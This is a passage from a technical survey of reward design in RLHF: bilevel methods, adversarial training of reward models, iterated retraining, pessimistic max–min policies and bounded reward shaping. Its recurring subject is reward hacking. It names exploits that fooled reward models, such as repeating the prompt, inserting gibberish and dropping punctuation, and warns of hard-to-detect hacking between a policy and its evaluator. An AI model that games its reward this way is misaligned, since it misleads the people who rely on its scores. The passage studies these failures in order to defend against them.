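For a single choice among answers, with the KL penalty in place of the bonus for randomness, the same approach gives a very simple formula. Differentiating the logarithm of the closed-form policy yields

$$\nabla_\nu\log\pi_r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\nu r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[\nabla_\nu r]\Big).$$

If the leader's objective is true utility, the hypergradient is the covariance of $u$ and $\nabla_\nu r$ under the trained policy, divided by $\beta$. A designer can estimate it from sampled answers and judgments of their utility. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that training reaches the closed-form policy.

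*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for designers who don't want the bonus for randomness to affect the final answer. The algorithm updates the reward and the policies in a single loop and slowly reduces the bonus to zero. In the limit, it breaks ties between best responses by choosing the most random one.

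To guarantee a squared gradient of size $\epsilon$, the algorithm needs a number of samples that grows like $\epsilon^{-10}$, compared with $\epsilon^{-3}$ if the bonus stays fixed. In a test that trained a small language model to write happy tweets, the algorithm reached a substantially better solution than comparable methods.

### Reducing two levels to one

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, use the closed-form solution more directly, to bring PARL's objective to larger language models. As in DPO, they write the reward in terms of the policy it induces:

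$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Choosing a reward is then the same as choosing a policy. For a policy $\pi_\theta$, the first term on the right is its *implicit reward*, written $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$. Substituting this expression into PARL's objective removes the inner problem, and $Z(x)$ cancels as it does in DPO:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y_w,y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

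This is DPO's objective, except that the pairs come from the policy in training instead of a fixed dataset. The gradient is DPO's usual gradient on those pairs plus a response term that makes high-scoring pairs more likely. Computing it requires no Hessian, inner loop or separate reward model. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the same reduction is exact when labelers rank several answers instead of two.

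The reduction assumes that the policy can match the closed-form solution for every reward. Gaur and colleagues object that this amounts to setting each answer's probability separately, which a neural network can't do.

SAIL also keeps PARL's incentive. The example with good and bad answers used the closed-form policy, so the distorted rewards in the table are also optima of SAIL's objective. Ding and colleagues notice the effect but regard it as an advantage, because the response term is greatest when the two answers are as diverse as possible, which they say helps the policy explore. But the term favors pairs whose winner the model already predicts confidently and correctly, so the model learns little from people's judgments of them.

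One version of SAIL needs no new human judgments. The policy labels its own response pairs using its implicit reward, and the original dataset serves as a partial check. On the self-labeled pairs, the policy can improve its score just by becoming more certain, whether or not it is right.

### Results with language models

Ding and colleagues limited the share of newly generated data to 30%, partly to save time and partly because the self-labeling version became unstable above that level. They trained Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion) on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the dataset's preferred ones.

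Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, later ran similar tests with the same two models. They also analyzed a simplified policy whose scores are linear in its parameters, and found that SAIL's objective is guaranteed to have a well-behaved peak only near the reference policy, where $\beta$ times the distance the parameters have moved is below about 0.174. In that region, if features have length at most 1, the implicit rewards of two answers differ by at most 0.35, so the model can't predict a preference more lopsided than 59 to 41.

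Their remedy, SAIL-RevKL, subtracts a further penalty, $\gamma D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is large when the policy stops giving answers that the reference policy gives. With a large enough $\gamma$, the simplified problem has a single peak within a bounded region and satisfies the PL condition there. The penalty also moves the peak, and a larger $\gamma$ can move it further.

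| Win rate against the dataset's preferred answers | DPO | SAIL | SAIL-RevKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, Ding and colleagues (self-labeled answers) | 34.2% | 46.7% | |
| Llama-3, Ding and colleagues (self-labeled answers) | 39.1% | 50.4% | |
| Phi-3, Wu, Liu and colleagues | 11% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3, Wu, Liu and colleagues | 22% | 23% | 34% |

SAIL beat DPO by 11 to 13 points in the original tests but by only 1 to 4 points in the later ones. The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, since Wu, Liu and colleagues count ties separately. Still, the later tests give much weaker support for the version of SAIL without the extra penalty.

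Neither comparison with DPO isolates the effect of the response term. DPO learned from a fixed dataset, while SAIL also learned from fresh answers, which could help on their own. Ding and colleagues excluded iterative DPO, which uses fresh answers without the response term, from their main baselines because it takes more computation. A direct test would train on fresh comparisons with and without the response term, then measure answer quality and how easy the pairs are to rank.

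The gains from SAIL-RevKL are also less clear than the win rates suggest. On Phi-3 its win rate was twice SAIL's, but its average GPT-4 score, measured relative to the dataset's answers, was slightly lower. When Wu, Liu and colleagues trained only the last layer of Phi-3, the setup closest to their theory, the best setting raised wins from 16% to 23% and losses from 40% to 43%, as ties fell. The added penalty makes the objective easier to optimize, but it doesn't remove the reward for pairs that are easy to rank. In the example with good and bad answers, the penalty would pull the policy back towards the reference policy's even split, and so towards more bad answers.

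## Training reward models on the outputs that exploit them

Bilevel methods such as PARL try to calculate how the policy will respond to a change in the reward. A designer can also test this by training a model to exploit the reward model and having its outputs judged, then retrain the reward model on those judgments.

The earlier example with a plain, a better and a bad answer shows why this can work. The reward model there gives 5 points to a bad answer whose true utility is −5. Among 500 random pairs of reference answers, about one includes the bad answer. If the designer instead samples 500 pairs from the policy trained at $\beta=1$, about 100 of them compare the bad answer with a different answer. Even an imprecise correction can help. If the new reward model scores the bad answer 0, the same as the plain one, a policy trained at $\beta=1$ reaches a true utility of 0.226 instead of −0.359.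 Training on the true utility would give 0.230.

### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automate both the search and the judging. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate language model, the adversary, to write answers that the target reward model scores well and a second reward model scores badly. The adversary's reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

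$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_1$ is the target's score, $r_2$ is the second model's score, and $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt. The constant $C$ makes any answer below that average a bad choice for the adversary. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, so once an answer clears the threshold, the adversary gains most by making the second model dislike it. In the three-answer example with $\lambda=10$, a second model that correctly scores the bad answer −5 would give the adversary $5+50=55$ for finding it.

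One round of Adv-RM works as follows:

1. Train the adversary by reinforcement learning, starting from an ordinary fine-tuned model.
2. Keep the answers that the target scores above average and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly, by at least 1.96 standard deviations more than on ordinary answers.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, and label the ordinary answer as preferred.
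4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.

Nobody checks the labels, which rest on the assumption that the target reward model is wrong when the models disagree this much. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption using a larger reward model as the gold standard. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the adversary's answers. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning of low quality only when it is strong.

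An occasional wrong label is a tolerable risk, since underrating a good answer does less harm than overrating a bad one.

The adversary found mistakes in three leading reward models. The table shows how often the targeted reward model preferred the adversary's answer while a judge preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, it includes a policy trained on the reward model for three times the duration that gave the best results.

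| Reward model attacked | Overtrained policy, human judges | Adversary, human judges | Adversary, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adversary, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

One reward model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Exploits for one model rarely worked on another.

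The overtrained policy mostly wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore trains the reward model against a more adversarial policy than the one it will be used to train. An RLHF policy is trained to score well and stay close to its reference, and nothing in that objective rewards finding answers that a second reward model scores very low. Experiments are needed to determine whether these extreme examples help with an ordinary policy.

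### What happened to later policy training

Bukharin and colleagues used Adv-RM reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, with language models judging the answers. The policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as it did with a conventional reward model. Yet the two reward models scored almost the same on RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models predict preferences (84.0% for Adv-RM and 83.3% for the conventional model), so comparing their predictions would have revealed little of this benefit.

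In the test with a gold reward model, the policy's best score was only slightly higher with Adv-RM. The main benefit was that the score hardly fell after its peak. A designer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from Adv-RM, but designers in real RLHF don't observe the true utility, so they don't know when the peak occurs.

Results were best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and got worse beyond that, perhaps because the adversary's answers resemble one another. After two rounds the attack stopped working, and further rounds added little. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Policies drifted less from the reference when their reward models had adversarial training, and a language-model judge preferred them. But stronger adversarial training brought no significant further gain and made the reward model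 worse at predicting held-out preferences.

Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF.

### Repeating RLHF with new comparisons

A designer can also use the policy itself as the adversary, by collecting comparisons of its latest answers and running RLHF again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested which ways of doing this work best. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, fitted a new 70-million-parameter reward model, and trained a 410-million-parameter policy.

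After a single round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the reference passed about 200. Policies restarted from the reference in later rounds kept a positive score even at high divergence. They did so even when the designer used only the newest comparisons, so the source of the data matters, not just the amount.

Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, but by the fourth round this also gave the reward model four times as much data. Sampling the same total number of comparisons from all rounds was only slightly better than using the newest ones, which suggests that much of the extra gain came from having more data. Old comparisons can also cover distinctions that new ones miss. In the three-answer example, the policy at $\beta=0.5$ gives the bad answer 93% of the time, so only about one in 500 of its pairs would compare the plain answer with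 the better one.

Combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, averaging their weights, or taking the lowest score did not clearly improve on using the newest model alone. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the results of pooling the data.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the reference policy in every round. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new weights led to steady improvement but didn't fix the worst runs. A corrected reward model has trouble repairing an overoptimized policy because training reinforces only the answers that the policy samples, and those answers have become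 less varied.

Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. The models were small, and the first reward model was trained on only about 1,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so the single round may have been a weak baseline.

*CoRe* (2026) applies the same remedy to video generation. It refits the reward model on the generator's current samples, because with a fixed reward model the reward rose while image quality declined. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy within a single run, using simulated human choices. Earlier algorithms of this kind collapsed after some number of batches, and a small change to the policy update prevented this.

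### Refreshing the reward model without new judgments

New judgments are expensive, so some methods update the reward model using only the policy's answers and the reward model's own scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, R2M. It gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the policy's last layer computes as it processes an answer. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scored answers to each prompt, treats the higher-scored answer as preferred, and trains the reward model's scoring layers on these pairs. An added term in the training objective widens the gaps between scores.

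Training a reward model on its own labels widens the existing gaps between rewards, much like lowering $\beta$. In the three-answer example, the reward model would label the bad answer the winner, and training on that label would increase its lead. Any real correction has to come from information in the hidden states or from how changes to shared weights affect other answers.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to make the labels more reliable. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that estimates the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. Answers that score well above this estimate count as good, and those that score well below it count as bad. SAVE leaves out the ones in between, though it becomes less strict as training goes on. It then trains the reward model to push the two groups' scores further apart and uses the new scores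 to update the policy.

Both research groups tested their methods on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed reference model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates for models trained with GRPO.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B (Huang and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B (Wang, Wu and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B (Wang, Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
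| None | 15.5% | 22.9% | 15.4% | 50.0% |
| Fixed reward model | 22.7% | 29.5% | 16.3% | 51.7% |
| Self-labeled pairs, no hidden states | 23.5% | 32.0% | | |
| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 17.5% | 52.0% |
| SAVE | | | 17.9% | 53.3% |
| New policy, SAVE's final reward model | | | 20.2% | 54.2% |

R2M gained 3 to 6 points over a fixed reward model in the original tests, but only about 1 and 0.3 points in the later ones. The later results make R2M's advantage look less certain, but they don't settle how well it works, because the tests used a different reward model and came from the developers of a competing method.

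The hidden states seem to carry useful information. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, R2M did worse than a fixed reward model. On a summarization task, R2M raised the win rate from 75% to 81%, while training on self-labeled pairs without hidden states lowered it to 67%.

SAVE modestly improved its reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, from 76.0% to 76.7% with the weaker policy and to 77.3% with the stronger one. When the researchers froze the policy, accuracy reached only 76.4% and 76.5%, so answers from an improving policy were somewhat more informative. Using just the highest- and lowest-scored answers, as R2M does, brought almost no gain. Restarting policy training with the improved reward model produced the best policy, which agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding about restarts.

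Wang, Wu and colleagues describe SAVE as a contest in which the reward model minimizes its loss while the policy looks for answers that increase it. They prove that ordinary reward training pushes the policy toward such answers under certain conditions, including that the training exposes the reward model's errors. But the loss measures how clearly the reward model separates answers it has labeled itself, so the loss can be low even when the reward model is confidently wrong. As in ordinary RLHF, each update also treats the sampled answers as fixed, so the designer reacts to the policy without anticipating it.

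### Training the policy against the worst plausible reward

A designer can also leave the reward model as it is and make the policy more cautious. Suppose the evidence is consistent with a whole set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible true utilities. The *max–min problem* is to find the policy with the best guarantee:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)].$$

An early and simpler form of caution was to train several reward models and lower an answer's reward when they disagreed, an approach associated with *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, moved closer to the max–min problem with a method called AdvPO. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features $e(x,y)$ from the reward model's last layer,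 and let the weights vary within a confidence region around their estimate $\hat\phi$. If $g$ is the average feature vector of the policy's answers minus that of some acceptable reference answers, the worst case is

$$\hat\phi^{\top}g - b\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g},$$

where $M$ summarizes the features seen in the comparisons and $b$ is the size of the region. The penalty grows when the policy's average answer moves in a direction that the comparisons barely covered.

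Using a single worst-case reward function is less pessimistic than penalizing each answer separately, because the same function has to apply to every answer. Suppose two answers have values of +1 and −1 on a feature whose weight is uncertain. Separate penalties would lower both rewards. But any change in the weight that lowers one answer's reward raises the other's by the same amount, so a policy that gives both equally often has the same average reward whatever the weight, and it incurs no penalty.

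On a summarization task, evaluators preferred AdvPO's summaries in 75% of cases and ordinary PPO's in 18%. On general dialogue, the figures were 31% and 20%, with ties in the rest. Some of AdvPO's advantage came from its use of reference answers. When PPO used them too, evaluators preferred AdvPO's summaries in 55% of cases and PPO's in 39%.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalize answers whose internal representations lie far from those of the starting model's answers. They found that answers that exploited the reward model were outliers in this representation space, and proved that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective.

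Liu and colleagues define $\mathcal{R}$ as the set of utilities with a fixed mean, a fixed variance and a given correlation $\rho$ with the learned reward under the reference policy. The worst utility in this set assigns lower values to answers that are more common under the trained policy than they would be if the reference policy were reweighted linearly by the learned reward.

In the three-answer example, only two utilities fit the correlation of 0.56. One is the true utility. The other values the plain, better and bad answers at 0.07, 0.20 and 10.7, which would make the "bad" answer by far the best. The max–min policy hedges by giving the better answer 95.2% of the time and the bad one 4.8%. Its expected utility is 0.71 under either utility, compared with a true utility of −0.359 for the KL-penalized policy at $\beta=1$. But if the sample used to estimate the correlation missed the bad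 answer, the estimate would be 1, the set of compatible utilities would contain only the learned reward, and the max–min policy would always give the bad answer.

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on language models, using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. A policy trained on an ensemble of reward models earned only slightly more true reward than the reference policy, and its worst-case reward was lower than the max–min policy's. Liu and colleagues note that a very broad set of possible rewards can make the policy too cautious, and suggest narrowing the set to rewards built from known features.

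The max–min problem reverses the order of moves in reward design. A designer who moves first chooses a reward by anticipating the policy $\pi_r$ it will produce, solving $\max_r \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}[u(y)]$. In the max–min problem, the designer chooses the policy first, and an imaginary opponent then picks, from a set of possible utilities, the one that gives the policy the lowest expected value. The designer needs the set to contain the true utility, but doesn't need a model of how a policy responds to a reward.

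In the example, training an ordinary policy on the worst-case reward would not reliably produce the max–min policy. The hardest mixture of the two utilities assigns the better and the bad answer the same value, 0.71, so the safe mix scores no higher than giving only the bad answer. A KL penalty removes this tie. If the max–min objective includes the penalty and $\mathcal{R}$ contains all mixtures of its members, the max–min policy is the unique best response to the worst-case reward. The designer can then reach it by ordinary RLHF with that reward, though finding the reward still means solving the max–min problem.

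### Exploits that the search misses

Adv-RM can find a mistake only if its second reward model doesn't share it, a limit that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. If both models in the three-answer example scored the bad answer 5, the adversary would receive a reward of $5-50=-45$ for finding it, and training would steer the adversary away from it. An RLHF policy trained on the first reward model would still find that answer.

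Language-model judges can share the reward model's errors too. For attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, human judges confirmed 83%, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. A designer relying on Llama 405B would have missed most of the exploits. The human figure comes from about 50 examples, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes earlier findings that adding a short phrase, or even a single punctuation mark, can lead language-model judges to give high scores regardless of quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) asks a language model to find flaws shared by the higher-scored training answers, so the method can only uncover flaws that the language model recognizes.

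Adv-RM's attack stops working after two rounds, but this shows robustness only to one adversary with 8 billion parameters and one objective. A stronger policy, or the same policy with more training, may find answers that this adversary never tried. The policies in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about how well the repairs would work against a much more capable policy. In SAVE, the reward model learned more from the stronger policy's answers, which weakly suggests that strength matters.

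Continued retraining also does not guarantee that the remaining exploits will be found. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. Rewards would then look stable while the answers still exploited the reward model.

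## Reshaping the reward for a policy held close to its base model

The adversarial and max–min methods assume that the reward model is wrong somewhere. Wang and colleagues consider a designer who knows the true utility but still shouldn't use it as the reward, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the base model (their name for the reference policy), which may have habits the user dislikes.

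Their example is a political prompt with two possible answers. The base model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If $\beta = 1$ and the reward is the true utility, the odds of the neutral answer grow by a factor of $e$, which raises its share to only 23%. The user's expected utility is then 1.23. If the designer instead scores the left-leaning answer 0 and the neutral one 3, the odds grow by a factor of $e^3$. The neutral answer's share rises to 69% and expected utility to 1.69.

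Exaggerating the scores further would help even more by this measure. With scores of 0 and 10, the policy would almost always be neutral, so without a limit on the scores there is no best reward. Wang and colleagues therefore require every score to lie between 0 and a bound $B$.

### The best reward within the bound

The leader now has to choose scores between 0 and $B$ that maximize $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[u]$, the expected true utility of the policy $\pi_r$ that they produce. For the score of a single answer $y$, the hypergradient formula from the section on PARL becomes

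$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[u]}{\partial r(y)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi_r(y)\,\big(u(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[u]\big).$$

A higher score draws probability from all the other answers in proportion to their shares. This helps if the answer is better than the policy's current average and hurts if it is worse. At the best reward, the leader can have no useful change left to make, so every answer above the average must already score $B$ and every answer below it must score 0:

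$$r^*(y) = \begin{cases} B & \text{if } u(y) > m,\\ 0 & \text{if } u(y) < m,\end{cases} \qquad\text{where } m = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}[u].$$

An answer exactly at the threshold can have any score in the range. The threshold $m$ must equal the average utility of the policy it produces.

Take three answers with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let $\beta = 1$ and $B = 2$. Suppose the designer gives 2 points to both of the better answers. The policy's average utility is then 1.23, so the middle answer is below average and shouldn't have received any points. If only the best answer gets 2 points, the average is 1.43 and only the best answer is above it, so this is the solution. Using the true utility as the reward gives an average of 1.35.

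It is sometimes better to reward other good answers along with the user's favorite. In a five-answer example from Wang and colleagues, the base model rarely gives the favorite. Rewarding only that answer yields a utility of 1.06, while also raising the reward for other good answers yields 1.39.

To find the threshold in general, Wang and colleagues define a function that depends only on the base model:

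$$F(m) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w_m(y)\,(u(y)-m)\big], \qquad w_m(y) = \begin{cases} e^{B/\beta} & \text{if } u(y)\ge m,\\ 1 & \text{if } u(y)<m.\end{cases}$$

$F(m)$ is positive if the policy produced by threshold $m$ has an average utility above $m$, and negative if the average is below $m$. They prove that $F$ is continuous and strictly decreasing, so it crosses zero exactly once, at the optimal threshold. Bisection can then find this point. In the three-answer example, $F(1) = 0.98$ and $F(2) = -1.30$, so the optimal threshold is between 1 and 2. Since $F(1.5) = -0.16$, it is below 1.5, and further halving leads to 1.429.

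A language model has too many possible answers to compute $F$ exactly, so the designer samples $M$ answers from the base model and averages over them. Unlike PARL, this requires no policy training or Hessian. But a small sample can miss the rare good answers the designer most wants to promote. If the base model gives an answer once in 100 times, a sample of ten will miss it about 90% of the time.

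### A softer threshold

The hard threshold has practical drawbacks. Two answers of almost equal quality can receive scores of 0 and $B$, and all answers on the same side of the threshold receive the same score. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the step with a smooth curve,

$$r_\alpha(y) = B\,\sigma\big(\alpha\,(u(y)-m)\big),$$

and call the method Stackelberg reward shaping (SRS). The number $\alpha$ sets how sharp the transition is. At $\alpha = 0$ every answer scores $B/2$ and the policy stays at the base model. As $\alpha$ grows, expected utility changes continuously and approaches what the hard threshold would give. If the true utility also lies between 0 and $B$, some value of $\alpha$ must therefore do at least as well as the true utility with the same $\beta$.

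That value may be large. In the three-answer example, expected utility is 1.18 at $\alpha = 2$ and 1.28 at $\alpha = 3$, both below the 1.35 that the true utility gives. It reaches 1.38 at $\alpha = 5$.

### Tests on two language models

Wang and colleagues tested SRS on *inference-time alignment*, which adjusts a model's next-token probabilities as it writes, without changing its weights. They used two methods, ARGS and controlled decoding. ARGS takes the ten most likely next tokens and uses the reward model to score the unfinished answer with each one added. Controlled decoding trains a separate network to predict the reward of the finished answer.

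Wang and colleagues tested SRS on Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, using prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and SHP, a collection of Reddit questions. They used public Skywork reward models as a proxy for the user's utility. They compared SRS with the unshaped reward and with two simple ways of rescaling it. Min–max scaling stretches the sampled rewards to fill a fixed range, and standardizing subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The table shows the average reward on 1,000 test prompts.

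| Method | Qwen, HH-RLHF | Qwen, SHP | Llama, HH-RLHF | Llama, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.76 | 2.95 | −0.24 | 1.62 |
| ARGS, unshaped | 3.23 | 3.26 | 1.87 | 2.97 |
| ARGS, min–max | 3.24 | 3.14 | 1.84 | 3.20 |
| ARGS, standardized | 3.02 | 3.15 | 0.37 | 2.83 |
| ARGS, SRS | 3.33 | 3.40 | 2.04 | 3.29 |
| Controlled decoding, unshaped | 3.09 | 3.10 | | |
| Controlled decoding, min–max | 3.17 | 3.09 | | |
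| Controlled decoding, standardized | 3.00 | 2.65 | | |
| Controlled decoding, SRS | 3.23 | 3.37 | | |

SRS had the highest reward in every setting, with about the same diversity and coherence as the other methods. Wang and colleagues left out controlled decoding for Llama because it didn't improve on the base model even with the unshaped reward. SRS also came first with a 27-billion-parameter model, scoring −6.31 against −6.80 for the unshaped reward. The extra computation took about 0.03 seconds for an answer that took ARGS 14 seconds.

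GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to 300 prompts. It rated the SRS answer as better or equal in 67% of comparisons with the unshaped reward, 70% with min–max scaling and 67% with standardizing. These figures are hard to interpret without the share of ties. The unshaped reward won 33% of its comparisons with SRS, so if another third were ties, the two methods would be about even.

To see whether the threshold mattered, Wang and colleagues tried two simpler bounded rewards on Qwen and SHP.

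| Reward | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped at $B$ | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid centered on the base model's average | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| SRS | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The position of the threshold seems to matter, but the experiments didn't use the one that the theory recommends. With $B = 15$ and $\beta = 2$, as in one of the ARGS settings, the weight $e^{B/\beta}$ in the formula for $F$ is about 1,800. Wang and colleagues capped it at 2 for numerical stability, and they also lowered the bound on prompts where the sampled rewards were close together. A smaller weight moves the threshold towards the base model's average. In the three-answer example, a weight of 2 would put the threshold at 0.93 instead of 1.43. The hard version would then also reward the middle answer, and expected utility would be 1.23, which is less than the true utility gives. The experiments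 therefore support a sigmoid centered slightly above the base model's average, but they provide little evidence about the optimal threshold.

### The same gain from a smaller β

In the political example, the scores 0 and 3 put the neutral answer three points ahead. The true utility puts it one point ahead, which has the same effect when $\beta = 1/3$. The designer can therefore get the improved policy by reporting the true utility and weakening the penalty.

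With only two answers, choosing a reward is equivalent to choosing $\beta$, because a reward can only set the difference between the two answers' rewards. With three answers, the threshold reward produces a policy that the true utility can't produce at any $\beta$. That policy isn't better, however, if the designer cares how far it moves from the base model.

| Reward | β | Share of worst answer | Share of middle answer | Share of best answer | Expected utility | KL distance |
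|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 1 | 17.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% | 1.350 | 0.323 |
| Threshold (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 22.0% | 13.2% | 64.9% | 1.429 | 0.474 |
| True utility | 0.8 | 12.6% | 26.3% | 61.2% | 1.486 | 0.475 |

The threshold reward beats the true utility at $\beta = 1$ by moving the policy further from the base model. When the designer allows the same distance for both, the true utility does better. The threshold reward gives the worst and the middle answer the same score, so their odds stay at 5 to 3. The policy gives the worst answer more often than it does with either of the other rewards.

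This holds in general, and the proof takes one line. Let $\pi_u$ be the policy trained on the true utility with penalty weight $\beta$, and let $\pi$ be any other policy at the same KL distance from the base model. The identity that gave the closed-form policy in the first section, which *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves for bounded rewards, applies to both policies. Subtracting one version from the other cancels the distances and leaves

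$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] = \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The best policy at a given distance is therefore the one that weights the base model exponentially by the true utility. In the example, the divergence on the right is 0.070. Multiplying it by 0.8 gives 0.056, which accounts for the gap between 1.486 and 1.429 except for a tiny part due to the difference in distance. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved the same optimality result in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, and also showed that any policy that nearly matches the best expected reward at a given distance must be close to the best policy.

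Wang and colleagues distinguish SRS from tuning $\beta$ on the grounds that their threshold depends on the prompt, so each prompt in effect gets its own reward strength. But the argument above also holds for averages over prompts. If the designer limits the average KL distance, optimizing the true utility with a single $\beta$ distributes that distance optimally, moving the policy further on prompts where this brings more utility.

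As the first section showed, a designer who gives closeness to the base model the same weight as the policy's training objective does should use the true utility as the reward. In the political example, exaggerating the scores to 0 and 3 raises the KL distance from 0.07 to 1.00. After subtracting the KL penalty at $\beta = 1$, such a designer gets 1.16 from the true utility, 0.69 from the exaggerated reward, and 1.10 from leaving the base model unchanged.

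The theorem of Wang and colleagues still holds, because it compares rewards with the same bound and the same $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and scores limited to between 0 and 2, the designer can't reproduce the effect of $\beta = 0.8$, which would require scores up to 2.5. The threshold reward makes the best use of a limited range. Whether a designer should accept that limit depends on the limit's purpose.

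### What the bound protects against

One of the two reasons Wang and colleagues give for bounding the reward is that a bound limits how far the policy can move from the base model. They prove that for answers of up to $T$ tokens, with a reward between 0 and $B$ at each step, the KL distance is at most $TB/\beta$. For a 128-token answer with $B = 15$ and $\beta = 2$, this allows a distance of 960, which is too large to be a real restriction. A designer who wants to limit the distance can also do so directly and use the true utility as the reward.

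The other reason for a bound is reward hacking. This reason is much stronger, but it assumes that the reward contains errors. The experiments use a learned reward model as the "true" utility. SRS finds the reward that makes the policy score highest on that model, so its success by this measure doesn't show that users would be better off.

The earlier example with a plain, a better and a bad answer shows what a bound can do about such errors. The reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 5, but the bad one is really worth −5. Suppose the designer believes the scores and uses them to compute the hard threshold, with $\beta = 1$.

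| Reward given to the policy | Share of better answer | Share of bad answer | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, unshaped | 20.4% | 11.3% | −0.359 |
| Threshold, $B = 2$ | 44.6% | 0.5% | 0.424 |
| Threshold, $B = 5$ | 93.3% | 0.9% | 0.886 |
| Threshold, $B = 6$ | 7.1% | 28.8% | −1.368 |

With a bound of 2 or 5, the threshold reward turns a harmful policy into a good one. It removes the bad answer's mistaken lead by giving it the same score as the better answer, so the bad answer stays about as rare relative to the better one as it was in the base model. Without a bound, true utility did not exceed about 0.107 at any $\beta$.

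However, this protection fails suddenly once $B$ exceeds about 5.4. The policy's average learned reward then rises above 1, so the better answer counts as below average and loses its bonus, and only the bad answer still has one. A designer watching the learned reward would see no warning, because the threshold reward is optimal by that measure at every bound.

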